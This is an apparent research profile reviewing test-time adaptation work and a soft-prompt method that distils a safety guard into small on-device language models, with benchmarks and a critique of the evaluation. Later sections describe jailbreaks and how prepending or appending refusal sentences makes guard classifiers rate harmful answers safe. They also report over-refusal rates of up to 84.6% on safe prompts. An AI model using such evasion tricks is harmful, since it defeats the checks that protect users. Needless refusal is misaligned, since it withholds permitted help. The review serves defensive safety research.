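Most tests also use complete inputs. *Test-Time Adaptation for Combating Missing Modalities in Egocentric Videos* (Ramazanova, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), which Alfarra co-wrote, addresses recordings from wearable cameras that sometimes lack sound or pictures. The method learns only from complete clips, training the model to give the same answer from sound, pictures or both while staying close to its original predictions. With pictures missing from 75% of kitchen clips, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 46.4%. In a sound-recognition task with 75% of the audio missing, it rose only from 28.3% to 29.8%, well below the 41.4% of a model that used pictures alone. Each adaptation step takes five times the computation of ordinary classification, though running parts of it in parallel keeps the delay to about double.

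Tests usually shuffle their images too, whereas a video shows the same object many times in a row. In *ADVMEM*, Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of over 220,000 images from tracklets, sequences of frames that follow one object. The SHOT variant's error was 39.3% on shuffled frames and 94.7% on tracklets, about the same as guessing among the 21 classes. Giving it a memory of past images barely helped, because the memory started empty. Filling the memory in advance with random noise, altered until the network assigned it to a chosen class, reduced the error from 93.4% to 48.9%. RoTTA, which is designed around such a memory, did not improve (51.3% before, 51.9% after). When objects of the same class also arrived in bursts, the SHOT variant's error was still 91.7%.

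### The cost of adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods save time by avoiding the backward pass, the calculation used to work out how to change a network's weights. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) only shifts the network's internal summary of each image so that the summaries centre on zero. With one batch of 64 images, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%, with almost no added computation. In Sreeram and colleagues' tests, NEO never came first on vision transformers without a time limit, but it came first in 81 of 225 timed comparisons.

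Other researchers now report in detail how much time adaptation adds. The method in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) adapts to one image at a time, and its search adds 87 milliseconds to a 652-millisecond network pass. For networks that store their numbers at reduced precision, the method in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) takes 1.10 times as long as running the network without adaptation, while rival methods that run the network twice take about twice as long. MEMO, which adapts to many altered copies of each image, is still slow. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that MEMO took 508 seconds to process 10,000 small images, which the unadapted network classified in 3.4 seconds.

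*Adapting in the Dark* (2026) applies the timed protocol to models that run on someone else's server and that users can reach only over the internet. A call to the server takes about 0.045 seconds and the local backward pass 0.003, so removing the backward pass would save very little time. The paper's method adapts with a small local model, which can run while the server is working, and it kept an accuracy of 62.5% under the time limit.

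## Making small language models safer on phones

A language model that runs on a phone doesn't need a server, but the phone has to do all the computing. Qualcomm's *Why smaller, more accurate GenAI models put safety front and center* (2024) lists privacy, security, cost and safety among the reasons to run small models this way. Qualcomm makes phone chips, so it has a commercial interest in running models on phones.

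Developers usually guard against harmful answers by pairing the language model with a guard model, a second language model that reads the prompt and the answer and labels them safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", a fixed refusal replaces the answer, such as "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter." Storing and running both models uses a lot of the phone's memory and computing power. The user also waits longer for the first word because the guard needs the complete answer.

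At Qualcomm, Alfarra has tried to get the guard's effect without running it. He and his co-authors train a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the user's text, so that the small model alone behaves as it would with the guard. This is a form of distillation, training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another model or system.

Alfarra, Dana Kianfar, Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos presented the method in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts* at an ICML workshop in 2025. On 2 December 2025, Qualcomm demonstrated it on a phone at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Tindall, in *Soft Prompts for On-Device Content Moderation*, describes this as the first use of the technique on a device. Mohammed Almousa joined the original four for the full paper, published in August 2026 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI. The workshop abstract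 describes a single training objective, while the full paper compares several.

### Training a soft prompt to imitate the guard

A language model turns each word or word fragment of a written prompt, such as "refuse dangerous requests", into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is made of vectors that need not correspond to any text, so training can set their numbers freely. Alfarra and colleagues use 100 of these vectors and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

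Suppose the model answers a prompt with y, and the guard gives that answer a probability α of being safe. The paper describes the guarded system as returning y with probability α and the fixed refusal with probability 1 − α.

For each training prompt, the original model writes an answer and the guard supplies α. The training program then works out q(y), the probability that the model with the soft prompt would write the same answer, and q(refusal), the probability that it would write the refusal. It adjusts the soft prompt to increase

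α · min(log(q(y)/α), 0) + (1 − α) · min(log(q(refusal)/(1 − α)), 0).

For a cake recipe request with α = 0.98, almost all the weight is on the first term, which rewards the model for giving the recipe as before. For a request for bomb-making instructions with α = 0.02, almost all the weight is on the second term, which rewards refusing. Each term stops growing once the model's probability reaches the guard's. The training prompts don't need to be labeled in advance because the guard labels them.

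### What the theorem guarantees

The paper measures how well the copy matches the original by total variation distance. If p(r) and q(r) are the probabilities that the guarded system and the soft-prompted model give response r, the distance is

D = ½ Σ |p(r) − q(r)|,

where the sum covers every possible response. D is 0 if the two always behave alike and 1 if they have no response in common.

Now let φ be any test that gives each response a score between −1 and 1. Alfarra and colleagues prove that the average scores of the two systems satisfy

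|E_p[φ(r)] − E_q[φ(r)]| ≤ 2D.

For example, if D is 0.05, the averages differ by at most 0.10. If safe responses score 1 and unsafe ones score −1, a gap of 0.10 means that the rates of safe responses differ by 5 percentage points. So if the guarded system responds safely to a prompt 99% of the time, the soft-prompted model does so at least 94% of the time.

This does not guarantee safety on every prompt. The theorem compares the model with the guarded system, so if the guard lets a harmful answer through, a perfect copy will give that answer too. D also varies between prompts, and training is only meant to reduce its average over the training prompts. An average of 0.05 could mean a distance of 1 on one prompt in twenty and 0 on the rest, and an attacker would look for the prompts where the distance is large.

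Alfarra's certificates for image classifiers included a radius calculated for each image. Here, he and his co-authors describe the distance after training as sufficiently small but do not report measuring it. They derive their training objective from an upper bound on D that can be very loose. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely answers, all safe. A perfect copy gives each answer a probability of 0.001, so D is 0, but the bound is 0.999.

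Two sample responses in the paper also suggest that D is sometimes large. The soft-prompted model refuses both requests, but with wording such as "I can't help with that" instead of the fixed sentence. Under total variation distance, a refusal in different words counts as a different response. If these samples are typical, D is close to 1 on such prompts and the theorem provides no guarantee, even though both systems refuse. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from its test results.

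### Tests on four small models

Alfarra and colleagues tested four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion weights: Llama3-1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-3B. They stored the weights at 4-bit precision to imitate use on a phone. The guard was Llama Guard 3 1B, made by Meta, which also developed the two Llama models. They trained the soft prompts on 10,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels, or on 5,000 from ToxiGen, which covers hate speech.

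The table shows the computation needed to produce one token (a word or word fragment), in billions of operations, with 512 tokens of context.

| Model | Alone | With guard | With soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 2.15 | 4.60 (+114%) | 2.35 (+9%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.84 | 5.28 (+86%) | 3.10 (+9%) |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.55 | 7.00 (+54%) | 5.00 (+10%) |
| Llama3-3B | 6.24 | 8.68 (+39%) | 6.80 (+9%) |

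The guard roughly doubles the computation for the smallest models but adds a much smaller proportion for the largest, because it always needs about the same amount itself. It also increases memory use by 30% to 100%, compared with less than 1% for the soft prompt. The soft prompt's share of the computation falls as conversations get longer, since it always has 100 vectors.

The main safety test used HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. A larger guard, Llama Guard 3 8B, classified the responses, and the safety score is the share it rated more likely safe than not. Adding the smaller guard raised Llama3-1B's score from 71% to 99%. Soft prompts trained on BeaverTails improved the scores of Gemma2-2B and Llama3-3B by about 20%. Training on ToxiGen produced smaller improvements.

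The training data contained no adversarial prompts like those in HarmBench, so the soft prompts did more than memorise particular requests. On 500 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), the score rose by more than 5% for both Llama models. On Llama3-3B, the soft prompt raised the score against "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak, from 37% to 77%, though the judge still rated nearly a quarter of the responses unsafe.

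### Comparing soft prompts with the alternatives

The same training objective can adjust other parts of a model. LoRA adds small trainable matrices inside the network, and a steering vector is a single learned vector added to the output of one layer. Alfarra and colleagues gave LoRA about as many trainable numbers as the soft prompt and tried seven learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

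Soft prompts had the highest safety score at every learning rate on both Llama models, sometimes beating LoRA by more than 20%. Steering vectors made Llama3-1B slightly safer and Llama3-3B less safe. This comparison is less even than the one with LoRA, because a soft prompt of length 100 has 100 times as many adjustable numbers as a single steering vector. The paper attributes the steering vectors' poor results to a lack of capacity.

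The authors also trained soft prompts with other objectives:

- KL distillation also imitates the guarded system but measures the mismatch by KL divergence, which penalises the copy heavily for making a common response of the original very unlikely. The theorem extends to this measure with a looser bound, √(2·KL).
- Perplexity training teaches the model to predict the next token in a dataset.
- REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, rewards the model directly for responses that the guard labels safe.

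KL distillation matched total variation distillation on safety. REINFORCE improved results on HarmBench only marginally. Perplexity training improved safety slightly at low learning rates but reduced it at high ones.

PPO, a more elaborate reinforcement learning method, raises Llama3-1B's score by about 4 points, from 71% to 75%. The gain looks larger when measured from 49.75%, but that is the model's score with an untrained soft prompt, whose random vectors disrupt it.

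### The cost in usefulness

Alfarra and colleagues measured usefulness on a phone with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as a word limit, and its prompt score counts a response only if it follows every instruction in the prompt. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and its flexible score allows some variation in how the model presents the answer.

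| Training objective | IFEval, prompt score | GSM8K, flexible score |
|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 58.4 | 52.5 |
| Total variation | 53.5 | 48.5 |
| KL | 57.0 | 45.1 |
| REINFORCE | 60.0 | 54.9 |
| Perplexity | 28.6 | 19.3 |

Distillation lowers the maths score by 4 or 5 points, which the paper calls minimal but which is noticeable in a model that solves only about half the problems. A real guard would presumably barely lower the score, since it has little reason to flag a maths solution. The loss therefore mostly reflects imperfect imitation. Taken at face value, the theorem implies that the average distance D on these problems is at least 0.04.

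Plain Llama3-3B refused 27.25% of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts labelled safe, which suggests that many of the prompts were borderline. The guarded system refused 35.9%, and the model with the soft prompt trained using total variation refused 36.1%. The soft prompt therefore added almost the same amount of excess caution as the guard, though these totals don't show whether both refused the same prompts.

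With KL distillation, the figure was 84.6%. KL distillation did well on IFEval, so a test of ordinary instructions would not have revealed the problem. Since the two objectives are equally good on safety, this problem is the clearest reason in the paper to prefer total variation.

### Can Llama Guard judge its own pupil?

The guard that trained the soft prompts and the judge that scored them are both Llama Guard 3 models. If both miss the same type of harmful answer, a soft prompt can fail to prevent that type and still get a high score.

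Alfarra and colleagues therefore repeated the HarmBench test with Granite Guardian, a guard from IBM. It rated the plain Llama3-1B and Llama3-3B 92.25% and 95.75% safe, which left much less room for improvement. Soft prompts raised the scores to 98.25% and 98.5%, gains of 6 and 2.75 points.

The soft prompts also reduced unsafe responses as judged by Granite Guardian, which is from outside the Llama family. The number it flagged fell from 31 to 7 out of 400 for the smaller model and from 17 to 6 for the larger. But Llama Guard had flagged about 116 of the plain Llama3-1B's responses, nearly four times as many as Granite Guardian, and the paper reports no human ratings to show which judge is more accurate.

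Guards can also classify a harmful response as safe because it contains the wording of a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train guards. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, and every refusal is labelled harmless. A guard trained on such data could learn to treat any response containing "I cannot fulfill your request" as safe, whatever comes after it.

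To test this, they inserted refusal sentences into harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They counted a failure when a guard had flagged the original answer but at least one of three refusal sentences changed the guard's verdict. They did not have access to Llama Guard 3's training data, but they tested both versions that Alfarra's team used.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 1B (trained the soft prompts) | Llama Guard 3 8B (judged them) |
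|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, refusal at the start | 18.1% | 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest, other sentences at the start | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| WildGuardTest, refusal at the end | 23.8% | 10.6% |
| BeaverTails, refusal at the start | 17.0% | 10.7% |
| BeaverTails, refusal at the end | 39.4% | 13.3% |

The judge is correct to rate a soft-prompted model's response as safe when the model refuses and stops, but it may make the same judgment when a response opens with a refusal and then helps anyway. In these two tests, a refusal at the start changed the 8B judge's verdict on only about 6% to 11% of harmful answers, so this weakness alone is unlikely to account for a 20% gain.

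The 1B guard is easier to fool, but distillation limits the damage. During training, the guard evaluates only answers from the original model, so training doesn't reward the soft prompt for adding a refusal to a harmful answer. The soft prompt could still learn to preserve harmful answers that the original model had prefaced with a disclaimer. REINFORCE and PPO are more vulnerable to this problem because they reward new responses that the guard accepts.

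A bigger concern is that the judge misses many harmful answers even when nothing is done to trick it. Feng and colleagues found that the 8B version caught only 52.6% of the harmful answers in BeaverTails and 62.4% in WildGuardTest. If it does as badly on HarmBench, some of the responses it counted as safe were harmful, both with and without the soft prompt. The reported scores are therefore better evidence that the models became safer than of how safe they are.

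A better judge may be possible. Feng and colleagues switched off the 1.9% of the 8B guard's internal components that they had linked to the mistake. On WildGuardTest, failures caused by an opening refusal fell from 6.4% to 0.35%, and the share of harmful answers caught rose to 77.3%. Rescoring the soft-prompted models with this version would show how much the original results depended on the judge.

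### Attackers and other languages

Alfarra and colleagues expect that a strong attacker with full access to the model could defeat the soft prompt. They argue that removing the guard at least leaves fewer parts to attack. That argument is weak, because an attacker would have to get past both the model and the guard in a guarded system, but only the model in this one. Full access is also more plausible on a phone than on a company's server, since the attacker may own the phone. An attacker who does might delete the soft prompt, but could delete a guard too.

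Distilling refusals can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* used LoRA to train three open models to refuse as OpenAI's o1-mini does, with about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in several languages. On a separate multilingual test, all three became easier to jailbreak, with success rates rising by up to 16.6 percentage points. Alfarra's method uses a different teacher and trains a different part of the model, so the result does not directly apply to it. But his team reports no multilingual tests, which a phone maker would need.

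For future work, Alfarra and colleagues suggest adapting the soft prompt to each request or adding a lightweight monitor. *Sysformer* already does something like the first, using a small additional network to rewrite the model's initial instructions, in vector form, after reading the user's prompt. The main model stays fixed, as in Alfarra's method, but the phone would also have to run the additional network.

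### Published views and other recent work

On his homepage, Alfarra lists language model safety among his interests and presents test-time adaptation and continual learning as ways to address both safety and domain shift. The soft prompt uses neither, since its training ends before release. In the 2026 paper, he and his co-authors write that safety training alone is not enough and that developers need several layers of defence. They add that no current method, including their own, makes a model completely immune to attack. A news and web search found no public statement by Alfarra on AI risk or governance more generally.

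He has also continued to publish on other subjects. DBLP lists *Masks Can Be Distracting*, a November 2025 paper with Pinneri, Louizos and others on how well diffusion language models, which fill in masked text, use their context. *EAGLE* (Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues, 2025), which Alfarra co-wrote, retrains the image-processing part of models that answer questions about pictures, so that they describe fewer things that are not there. *Towards Faster and More Compact Foundation Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ghunaim, Villa and colleagues, 2025), which he also co-wrote, found that the later layers of a large chemistry model add little, which suggests that a smaller version could do nearly as well.
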